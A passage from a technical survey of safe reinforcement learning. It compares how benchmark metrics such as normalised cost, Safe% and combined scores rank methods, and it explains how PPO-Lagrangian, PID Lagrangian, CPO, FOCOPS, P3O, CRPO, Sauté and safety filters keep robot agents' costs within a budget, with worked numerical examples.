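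The violation rates in that setting were 39.2% and 26.0%, so about 81% and 75% of the violating episodes were also catastrophes. The catastrophe rate adds little to the violation rate when most violations are severe, but it is more useful when many episodes exceed the budget slightly. The factor of four is a convention, and a histogram of episodic costs would avoid choosing a factor.

### Normalised cost for learning from logged data

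Some agents learn only from recorded episodes, without acting in the environment during training. They cause no harm while learning, so cost rate and cumulative violation do not apply, and researchers score only the finished policy. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a collection of such recordings, known as DSRL, and scores policies on it with

$$R_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon}$$

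where $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average return and cost, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest recorded returns for the task, $\kappa$ is the budget, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that allows for a budget of zero. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

The rule is still in use in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which sets a budget of 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on two other suites. A normalised cost of 1 on a Safety-Gymnasium task therefore means a cost of 10, and a policy that just meets the common budget of 25 would score 2.5 and fail. The return scale also differs from Safety Gym's. If recorded returns range from 10 to 50, a policy with a return of 30 scores 50 out of 100, whereas dividing by the highest return would give 60. The highest recorded return may come from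 an unsafe episode, in which case even the best safe policy scores below 100.

Averaging normalised costs can hide a failure. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs each method with three budgets and three seeds and averages the results. Suppose the budgets are 10, 20 and 40 and a method has a cost of 15 each time. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so it counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest budget by 50%. Safety Gym's violation formula would still show that overshoot.

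A normalised cost below 1 also describes only an average, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a finite number of test episodes can only estimate that average. The 2026 study of logged data uses 20 test episodes per training run. If a policy has a one-in-four chance of taking 100 unsafe steps in each episode, 20 episodes could easily include three bad ones, for an average of 15 unsafe steps, or seven, for an average of 35.

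### Counting safe tasks and wins

Papers that cover many tasks often reduce safety to a count. In CRAX, "Safe%" is the share of tasks on which a method's average cost is below 25, and "Wins" is the number of tasks on which a method has the highest return among the methods that meet this cost limit.

Safe% depends heavily on tiny differences near the budget. At Level 2, PPOPID, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller, scores 50%. Its four failures have costs of 25.3, 26.1, 25.2 and 26.5. With a tolerance of 5%, which puts the limit at 26.25, three of the four pass and the score becomes 88%. With a tolerance of 10%, or a limit of 27.5, it is 100%. The costs that Tomilin and colleagues publish allow the same calculation for other methods:

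| Method, Level 2 | Tasks below 25 (of 8) | With 5% tolerance | With 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| P3O | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| CRPO | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| PPOPID | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| PPOCost | 3 | 3 | 3 |

PPOPID rises from fifth place to a tie for first. PPOCost, which subtracts cost from reward, stays at three because its failures are large, with costs between 33.8 and 333. The original measure does not show that PPOPID exceeded the budget by at most 6%, while PPOCost exceeded it by up to about twelve times the budget.

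We should expect near misses from any method that steers cost towards the budget. If its cost averages 25 and varies a little from run to run, about half its runs will land slightly above 25. A strict cut-off favours methods that stay well below the budget, often by giving up return. Tolerances are open to two fair objections. A limit of 27.5 is just a different budget, and someone who picks it after seeing the results can pick whichever limit makes their method look best. Announcing the tolerance in advance would meet the second objection. Another option is to train with a target of, say, 23 and score against 25, which keeps the limit strict and gives the method room to vary.

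Wins has the same problem and some others. On Point Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS has a return of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPOLag has 34.3 at 24.9. PPOLag gets the win, although its return is 8% lower and the costs differ by only 0.2. PPOPID, with a return of 34.0 at the same cost as PPOLag, gets no win. Over all three levels, PPOLag has two wins, and so does unconstrained PPO, which was within budget on only 12% of tasks. PPO's wins come from two tasks on which the budget does not bind. A count of wins needs to exclude such tasks, because including them rewards methods that ignore safety.

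### One score, a pair or a curve

A single number that combines return and safety makes ranking easy, and Wagner and colleagues have probably the most natural one for tasks where no violation is acceptable. Over $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$,

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$$

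Safe reward counts the return from an episode with a violation as zero but subtracts nothing for the violation itself. On Point Goal, FOCOPS has a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO (2.2 compared with 1.6), even though only 34% of its episodes are free of violations, compared with 68% for SB-TRPO, and its average cost is 88 instead of 18. FOCOPS scores higher because it earns enough in its violation-free episodes to make up for the zeros from the rest.

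Negative returns cause another problem, because replacing a negative return with zero raises the score. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian has an average return of −0.47 but a safe reward of −0.29. Wagner and colleagues report safe reward with safety probability, and they also give the raw return and cost, which let readers spot both problems.

Ramanujam and colleagues argue that a single score can obscure the trade-off between return and violations, and they use a weighted score only after a first filter. They keep the methods that are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other method has both a higher return and a lower violation. They then calculate

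$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1 - \alpha)\tilde{C}$$

for 101 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, where $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$ are return and violation rescaled to between 0 and 1. The method that comes out on top for the largest part of the range is the best performer for that environment.

Trying every weight is fairer than choosing one, but the rescaling can undo the benefit, as they warn. Take three made-up methods and a budget of 25, and set the lowest value of each measure to 0 and the highest to 1:

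| Method | Return | Cost | Rescaled return | Rescaled cost | Weights at which it leads (of 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Middling | 80 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 58 |
| Reckless | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 35 |

The middling method easily scores highest, even though its cost is twice the budget. The reckless method's cost is so high that it stretches the scale, and the difference between costs of 10 and 50 nearly disappears. Without the reckless method in the comparison, the cautious and middling methods would score about the same.

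The Pareto filter does not use the budget either. In the SafeOR-Gym results, TRPO-Lagrangian is Pareto-efficient in seven environments but within the budget of 25 in only five, so at least two of its efficient results were over budget. It also performed best in two scheduling problems that no method solved reasonably well. Ramanujam and colleagues report these counts together, and the number of environments within budget is the one to read first.

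Reporting return and cost as a pair, alongside the budget, avoids all of these distortions and lets readers apply their own scoring rule. A combined score can still help to summarise dozens of tasks, provided the pairs are available for checking. A single pair shows how a method performs at only one budget. Training each method at several budgets and plotting return against cost shows how performance changes with the budget, but takes several times as much computation.

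*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) plots a different curve, which compares methods at equal return on CartPole, a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The study groups results by return and, within each group, compares the share of unsafe episodes and the average amount by which the pole tilts beyond a safety margin of 7 degrees. Near the top return of about 500, the new method had the lowest share of unsafe episodes in almost all cases. An agent cannot look safe on this plot just by doing less of the task, because that puts it in a lower group. However, the comparison only covers returns that both methods reach. If a constrained method never gets near the return of the unconstrained baseline, the plot cannot compare the two at the top of the range.

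## How the common training methods keep cost within the budget

Most methods in current comparisons build on PPO, which does not account for cost by itself. Training methods differ in what they do when a policy is over budget. Some gradually raise a penalty, while others stop optimizing for return until cost has come down. Two methods can therefore finish with the same return and cost after very different training runs.

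### PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, adjusts the network using that batch, and repeats. For each action it estimates an advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(q_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\bigr)\right]$$

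where $q_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the value in CRAX, raising the probability of a good action from 20% to 26% improves the score, but raising it further adds nothing. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this clipping because maximising without a limit would change the policy too much in one update. An older algorithm, TRPO, sets an explicit limit on the change, called a trust region. Clipping approximates that limit without TRPO's more expensive second-order calculations, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Cost has advantages too, so the same procedure can push cost down.

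### A fixed penalty

PPOCost trains PPO on $r_t - w c_t$, with $w = 1$ in CRAX. This formula doesn't include the budget of 25, so training doesn't steer cost towards it. At Level 1, the same weight was much stricter than necessary on Humanoid Velocity, where the final cost was 1.0, and far too lenient on Point Push, where it was 150.8.

The useful range of weights on cost can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a four-legged "ant" to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. The ant earned high reward but incurred very high cost with a weight of 1, while a weight of 5 kept cost low but the ant never learned to earn reward.

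### The Lagrange multiplier

PPOLag replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's average return and episodic cost. After each batch, it adjusts the multiplier by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

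where $K_I$ is a learning rate. Suppose that three successive policies have costs of 60, 35 and 20, the budget is 25, $K_I$ is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at zero:

- At a cost of 60, the multiplier becomes $0 + 0.01 \times 35 = 0.35$.
- At a cost of 35, it becomes $0.35 + 0.01 \times 10 = 0.45$.
- At a cost of 20, it becomes $0.45 - 0.01 \times 5 = 0.40$.

The multiplier is higher when cost has fallen to 20 than it was when cost was 60. If cost stays at 20, the multiplier takes eight more updates to fall back to zero, and until then the agent gives up return for safety that the budget does not require.

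This delay causes the oscillation. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, it equals $K_I$ times the running sum of all past excesses. It keeps growing until cost is back at the budget, so it penalizes cost most heavily just when cost no longer needs to fall. Cost then drops well below the budget and the multiplier shrinks. By the time cost starts to rise again, the multiplier is too small to stop it at the budget.

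A simple model makes the cycle explicit. Let $x$ be the excess cost and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier that would hold cost steady, and suppose that cost falls faster the further $\lambda$ is above $\lambda^*$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -b\,(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = K_I\, x \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -b K_I\, x$$

The last equation also describes a weight on a frictionless spring, which oscillates forever. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) plots the same lag in a real training run. Its fuller analysis includes a friction term, which comes from the curvature of the return and cost functions, so real oscillations may die out.

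The multiplier's starting value also matters. CRAX starts it at zero, so the agent initially trains as if there were no constraint. Achiam and colleagues also tried a starting value of 1,000 on tasks with a simple point robot, which kept cost within the limit but substantially reduced return. A high starting value may not protect the agent for long, because the multiplier can fall before the agent learns a new skill that requires a higher multiplier. On the ant's circle task, cost stayed close to the limit until the ant learned to run, around the 350th update, and then spiked. Such late spikes are probably more common in complex tasks, where agents take longer to learn the skills that make them dangerous.

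With a budget of zero, $J_c - d$ is never negative, so the plain rule can raise the multiplier but never lower it. This may partly explain why PPOLag agents in HASARD learned to do nothing under a zero budget.

### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers call a rule that reacts to the running sum of past errors integral control. Stooke and colleagues add two terms from standard control theory, a proportional one for the present excess and a derivative one for a rise in cost:

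$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \partial_k\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the excess, $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the running sum, and $\partial_k = \max(0, J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the rise in cost since the last update. With $K_P = 0.02$, $K_I = 0.01$ and no derivative term, the earlier example becomes:

| Cost | Excess | Running sum | Plain rule | With proportional term |
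|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.70 + 0.35 = 1.05 |
| 35 | 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 |
| 20 | −5 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30 |

The multiplier is now highest when cost is highest, and it falls as cost falls. In the spring model, the proportional term adds $-bK_P\,\frac{dx}{dt}$ to the last equation, which damps the swings as friction would. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before a violation. If the fourth policy had a cost of 24, the term would add $4K_D$ to the multiplier because cost had risen from 20, even though the policy was still within budget.

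Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on four Safety Gym tasks, and it reduced the total excess cost during training on all of them as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1. A higher $K_I$ could also remove the oscillations without a proportional term, but it lowered return because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. For the four-legged Doggo robot, they used budgets between 50 and 200, so those results give little evidence of how well the method keeps Doggo within the usual budget of 25.

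CRAX's version, PPOPID, relies almost entirely on the proportional term. Tomilin and colleagues apply the gains to cost per step, with $K_P$ set to 10 and the other two set to 0.01. In 1,000-step episodes, successive costs of 60, 35 and 20 give multipliers of about 0.35, 0.10 and 0. For the same costs, CRAX's PPOLag, with a learning rate of 3, gives 0.105, 0.135 and 0.12. PPOPID therefore reacts more strongly at first, and its multiplier drops to about zero as soon as cost is within budget.

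A multiplier that depends only on the present excess is zero when cost equals the budget. If a task needs a positive multiplier to hold cost at the budget, cost therefore settles slightly above it. The running sum normally keeps the multiplier positive, but CRAX caps the sum at 1.0, so it adds at most 0.01 to the multiplier. This could explain why PPOPID narrowly missed the budget on four Level 2 tasks. A test of different gains gives this explanation some support. On Point Goal, cost settled at 28.3 with $K_P = 1$ but at 25.1 with $K_P = 10$ or 30. Cost also fell with a higher gain on Reacher Reach, where a robot arm reaches for targets among hazards, but it rose on Point Push. Each setting had only three seeds.

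The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards become ten times larger, the multiplier must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training on Safety Gym's easiest Point Goal task then looked almost the same whether they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. CRAX normalises advantages, which may have a similar effect.

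### CPO

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) works out a new multiplier at every update instead of carrying one over. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first constraint predicts the new policy's cost from episodes that the old policy collected. The second keeps the two policies close enough for the prediction to be useful.

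Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network, so CPO uses linear approximations of return and cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance between policies. It then shortens the step until it satisfies the constraints on the sampled data. If the current policy has a cost of 20, the update may let the predicted cost rise to 25 in exchange for more return. If the cost is 60, there may be no permitted step that brings it down to 25, in which case CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost, even if return falls.

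Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one exact update can exceed the budget:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This guarantee is weaker than it looks. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_c = 0.1$, it allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues allowed for such errors by adding a safety margin to the cost, namely the probability, according to a learned model, that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

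The 2017 CPO experiments used the circle task and a second task in which robots collect apples and avoid bombs. With CPO, cost went almost directly to the limit in every experiment, whereas a method with the plain multiplier rule often corrected too much or too little.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the opposite on Safety Gym. CPO's average normalised violation was more than twenty times that of either Lagrangian method. On the Doggo tasks, CPO scored 1.065, slightly worse than unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues attribute the contradiction with the 2017 result to CPO's approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier test tasks.

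Ray and colleagues also left out CPO's learned safety margin. This omission probably explains only part of the failure, because CPO had nearly met the limit without the margin in 2017. They used three seeds and tuned the methods by hand, so some of the gap may come from tuning. Still, CPO is an early example of a method that kept to the limit on simple tasks but not on harder ones.

In the 2025 tests by Wagner and colleagues, which set the budget at zero, CPO and its relative C-TRPO were safe largely because they did not do the task. These tests don't show whether CPO would now keep to a budget of 25 on the tasks where it failed in 2019, and CRAX does not include CPO.

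Later work also limits each update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's trust-region update, while *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) limits the predicted rise in cost per update to a fixed fraction of the unused budget. If that fraction is 20% and a policy has a cost of 15 against a budget of 25, the next policy's cost may rise to 17, and the one after that to 18.6. In theory, cost approaches the budget without crossing it, but prediction errors can still push it over.

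### FOCOPS

FOCOPS starts from the same constrained update as CPO but first solves it as if the policy could be any set of probabilities, and not only one that the network can represent. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, show that the best new policy is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}\, \exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

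where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\tau$ controls how strongly the policy reacts to advantages. Suppose that two actions are equally likely. One is fast and dangerous, with advantages of 1 for both reward and cost, and the other is slow and safe, with advantages of −1 for both. With $\tau = 1.5$, the new probability of the dangerous action is 79% if $\lambda$ is 0, 50% if it is 1, and 21% if it is 2.

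FOCOPS then trains the network to match $\pi^*$, skipping states where the network's policy has already moved too far from the old policy. This avoids CPO's linear approximations and its calculations with a very large matrix, but errors from limited data remain.

FOCOPS updates its multiplier by the plain Lagrangian rule with an upper limit, so the multiplier can still lag behind cost. Belouadah and colleagues point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ also assumes that the current policy is within budget. When the policy is over budget, FOCOPS depends on the multiplier to bring it back.

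Recent results for FOCOPS are mixed. In the 2025 tests with a budget of zero, it was far from violation-free on Point Goal. On CRAX in 2026, with a budget of 25, it met the limit on six of eight Level 1 tasks. It exceeded the limit by 0.1 on Point Goal and had a cost of 32.5 on Point Circle, where a robot orbits a fixed point inside a boundary.

### P3O

P3O adds a penalty to PPO that only applies above the budget. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

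$$L = L_r + \kappa \max(0,\, L_c), \qquad L_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\bigl(q A_c,\; \text{clip}(q, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_c\bigr)\right] + (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)$$

where $L_r$ is PPO's objective with its sign reversed, $q$ is PPO's probability ratio, and $\kappa$ is the penalty factor. $L_c$ is positive when the predicted cost of the new policy exceeds the budget. Otherwise the penalty vanishes and P3O trains exactly like PPO.

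The delivery robot shows why this differs from an ordinary penalty. Suppose the robot loses $\kappa$ points for each unit of average cost above 25. The machinery route scores $30 - 35\kappa$. The mix of one machinery trip to seven wall trips keeps its full return of 23, because its average cost is exactly 25 and incurs no penalty. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the machinery route scores higher, at 26.5. The mix scores higher whenever $\kappa$ is above 0.2, however large $\kappa$ is. An ordinary penalty with a weight above 0.5 would send the robot around the outside and cut its return to 12.

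Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the problem's Lagrange multiplier. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and a very large $\kappa$ magnifies errors in the predicted cost. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising $\kappa$ gradually or fixing it and normalising the advantages.

In CRAX, $\kappa$ starts at 0.01 and rises in 10% increments while the policy is over budget. It takes 49 increments to reach 1, so early in training the agent learns the task with almost no penalty. Later, P3O raises return until the predicted cost reaches the budget, and small prediction errors can then put the policy over it. At Level 1, its final cost was above 25 on Point Goal (25.2), Point Push (26.7) and Point Circle (29.0).

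### CRPO

CRPO has no multiplier at all. At each update, Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, apply a simple rule:

$$\text{if } J_c(\pi_k) \le d + \eta, \text{ take a step that raises } J_r; \quad \text{otherwise, take a step that lowers } J_c$$

where $\eta$ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of zero and costs of 60, 35 and 20, CRPO takes two steps to reduce cost and then one to increase return. It has no leftover pressure to work off, whereas the plain multiplier would still be at 0.40.

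Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO's violation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ updates, compared with $1/N^{1/4}$ for an earlier Lagrangian method. After 10,000 updates these factors are 0.01 and 0.1, although the constants in front of them also matter. The proof covers a policy picked at random from those that passed the cost check. CRAX instead scores the final policy, whose last update may have been a step towards more return. CRPO's Level 1 costs were close to the budget on Point Goal (24.8), Point Push (25.0) and Point Circle (24.7), but reached 29.0 on Humanoid Velocity.

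Steps that reduce cost don't take the task into account, which can prevent an agent from learning it. On Walker Pathway at Level 1, CRPO had a return of 1,147 and a cost of only 7.3, while PPO had a return of 8,262 and also stayed within budget. This may be because CRAX checks cost per step. If an untrained walker soon falls, the cost of falling is spread over only a few steps and can put it over the per-step limit. CRPO would then try to reduce cost before the walker had learned to walk.

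### Sauté

Under the other methods, the agent cannot tell how much cost it has already run up in an episode. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z_t$ to its observation and change the reward once the budget is gone:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad \tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

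where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost and $n$ is a penalty. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the new reward. Sauté aims to keep every episode within budget and not only the average, but strictly speaking this requires an infinite penalty. An agent can also train with many different starting budgets and so learn one policy for all of them.

Dividing by $\gamma_c$ means that the counter refills. With a discount of 0.99 and a starting budget of 25, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.25 at every step has $(25 - 0.25)/0.99 = 25$ left after each one. It can continue like this for 2,000 steps and run up a cost of 500 without ever using up its budget. CRAX's PPOSauté uses this discount, and its Level 1 results fit the calculation well:

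| Task | Steps per episode | PPO cost | PPO cost per step | PPOSauté cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 100.4 | 0.10 | 94.0 |
| Point Circle | 1,000 | 45.0 | 0.05 | 46.0 |
| Point Push | 2,000 | 227.7 | 0.11 | 244.3 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 1,153 | 0.58 | 480.5 |

On the first three tasks, even unconstrained PPO keeps its cost below 0.25 per step, and PPOSauté hardly reduces it. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO's cost is well above 0.25 per step, and PPOSauté lowers it to 0.24. This suggests that PPOSauté's high costs in CRAX come mostly from the discount.

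With the discount corrected to 0.999, the counter stays level at a cost of 0.025 per step, which is the intended 25 per 1,000 steps. But when Tomilin and colleagues tried this setting on Point Goal, they got a cost of 0.2 and a return of −0.6, so the agent avoided hazards by not doing the task.

### Violations during training on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues also tracked PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS during Level 1 training, with ten seeds per method. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, and FOCOPS was fastest on three. P3O also had the largest cumulative violation on five of the six tasks where any method exceeded the budget, the exception being Point Circle. No method exceeded the budget on the other two tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway. P3O's fast learning and large violations are both what one would expect from a penalty that starts near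 zero.

On every task where either method violated the budget, PPOPID violated it less than PPOLag, as expected from its stronger early reaction. PPOPID's final return was within about 1% of PPOLag's on four of the six tasks, 11% lower on Reacher Reach, and 35% lower on Point Push. Results on Point Push vary a lot between seeds, so the difference there may be partly due to chance.

Humanoid Velocity has the clearest contrast between training and the final result:

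| Method | Over budget during training | Final cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | Yes | 1,153 | 5,376 |
| PPOLag | Yes | 12.0 | 2,443 |
| PPOPID | Yes | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| P3O | Yes | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| FOCOPS | No | 3.1 | 228 |

All four constrained methods ended well within the budget, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and its return was 4% of PPO's. Its humanoid barely moved forward, so it stayed under the speed limit. FOCOPS also learned very little on Walker Pathway and on Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to keep some of its feet off the ground.

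On Point Push and Point Circle, every method clearly exceeded the budget during training. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. All four methods learn about cost only from episodes they have already run, so they cannot prevent the first violations. Those violations hardly matter for a robot that trains only in simulation. If the robot has to learn on real hardware, PPOPID looks like a better choice than P3O, even though P3O learns faster.

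## Methods that block unsafe actions or predict them

PPOLag, CPO and similar methods cannot prevent the first violations, because they learn what counts as a violation only from past episodes. A robot that has never touched a pillar gets the same data whether pillars are harmless or dangerous.

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if it could lead to harm. A world model is a learned simulation of the environment, where the agent can try out actions without real consequences. Both methods need knowledge of how the environment behaves, which comes from a written model, a simulator or recorded data. Published violation counts often leave out the unsafe steps taken to get this knowledge.

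### One decision with a safety filter

A filter has to act well before the unsafe step, because at the last moment there may be no safe action left. Take a made-up robot car that is 1.3 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 2 metres per second. It can speed up or brake by 2 m/s per second, and it picks a new action every tenth of a second:

| Proposed action | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Filter |
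|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2.2 m/s | 1.09 m | 1.21 m | Blocks |
| Keep speed | 2.0 m/s | 1.10 m | 1.00 m | Allows |
| Brake | 1.8 m/s | 1.11 m | 0.81 m | Allows |

If the car accelerates, it will hit the wall even if it brakes fully from then on, although none of the three actions is itself an unsafe step. The filter has to keep the car inside the safe set, which is the set of states from which the car can still avoid failure forever.

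For robots whose dynamics nobody has written down, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, use a "rollout" filter. It needs a fallback policy, trained only to avoid failure. Each decision has four steps:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates that action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy.
3. If the simulated car comes almost to a standstill without a violation, the real car takes the proposed action.
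4. Otherwise, the real car takes the fallback policy's action.

After every action the filter allows, the car has a stopping plan that the filter has already tested, so it can always follow that plan at the next step. This works only if the simulation matches the environment and standing still is safe. Stopping is not safe for a car in the path of a moving obstacle or a walking robot in mid-stride.

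Oh and colleagues also test a "value" filter, which takes less computation because it skips the simulation. Instead, a neural network estimates how close the agent will come to failure if the fallback policy takes over.

### When a filter costs no return

Filters have a reputation for reducing return, because they restrict what the agent can try. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not have this effect in the long run. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that are certain to keep the agent in the safe set, a perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies

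$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

It makes every action safe and leaves actions alone if they are already safe. Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter, the rewards and the environment's dynamics stay the same throughout. Three results follow:

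- The agent never violates the constraint during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
- The best policy learned with the filter, run through the same filter afterwards, has the same return as the best policy that never violates the constraint.

The last result rests on one equation. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor, then

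$$\max_{a \in A}\Bigl\{ r\bigl(s,\phi(s,a)\bigr) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\right] \Bigr\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right] \Bigr\}$$

On the left, the agent proposes any action and the filter may change it. The filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, so the same actions are available on both sides and every state has the same value.

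The theorem uses the best policy with no violations as its point of comparison. For the delivery robot with three routes, that policy takes the outside route and has a return of 12. A perfect filter would let the robot learn to reach 12, while a budget of 25 would allow 23 and the unconstrained baseline reaches 30. The theorem therefore rules out any loss beyond that caused by the zero-violation rule, but the rule itself can still remove most of the return.

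An approximate filter can be too strict or too permissive. If it requires an extra 0.2 metres of stopping distance, it also blocks the car from keeping its speed, so the maximum on the left covers fewer actions and the best achievable return may fall. If it allows an unsafe action, the car may leave the safe set, and Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy is certain to avoid failure from there. A filter that changes while the agent is learning also violates the assumption that the environment stays constant. Even with a perfect filter, the theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes.

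### The Safety-Gymnasium test

Oh and colleagues tested both filters with a wheeled car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car drives to a fixed target among four pillars inside a square wall. In Circle, it drives fast around a circle without crossing the wall. They trained SAC with each filter, SAC without a filter, and CPO, using five seeds. They compared violations after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

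Training with the rollout filter produced no violations on either task. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO. Both filtered versions matched or exceeded the return of the two baselines, and the rollout filter achieved clearly the highest return on Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helps there by preventing unproductive crashes, since a car driving fast near the wall often hits it. CPO learned much more slowly, but eventually reached about the same return as the other methods on Goal.

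The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. It excludes any violations during the fallback policy's 2 million training steps, which is 20 times as many steps as in the Goal comparison. This is reasonable if the fallback policy is trained in a simulator or if many later tasks reuse the filter, but it would be misleading for a robot learning from scratch on real hardware. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so the results probably overstate its performance somewhat.

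The tasks were also easy for filters. Obstacles stayed in the same places, and every violation ended the episode, so even unfiltered SAC lost future reward by crashing. When avoiding violations also increases reward, one would expect roughly equal return with and without a filter. A task where the unsafe route earns more reward would be a harder test.

### Exact shields in larger environments

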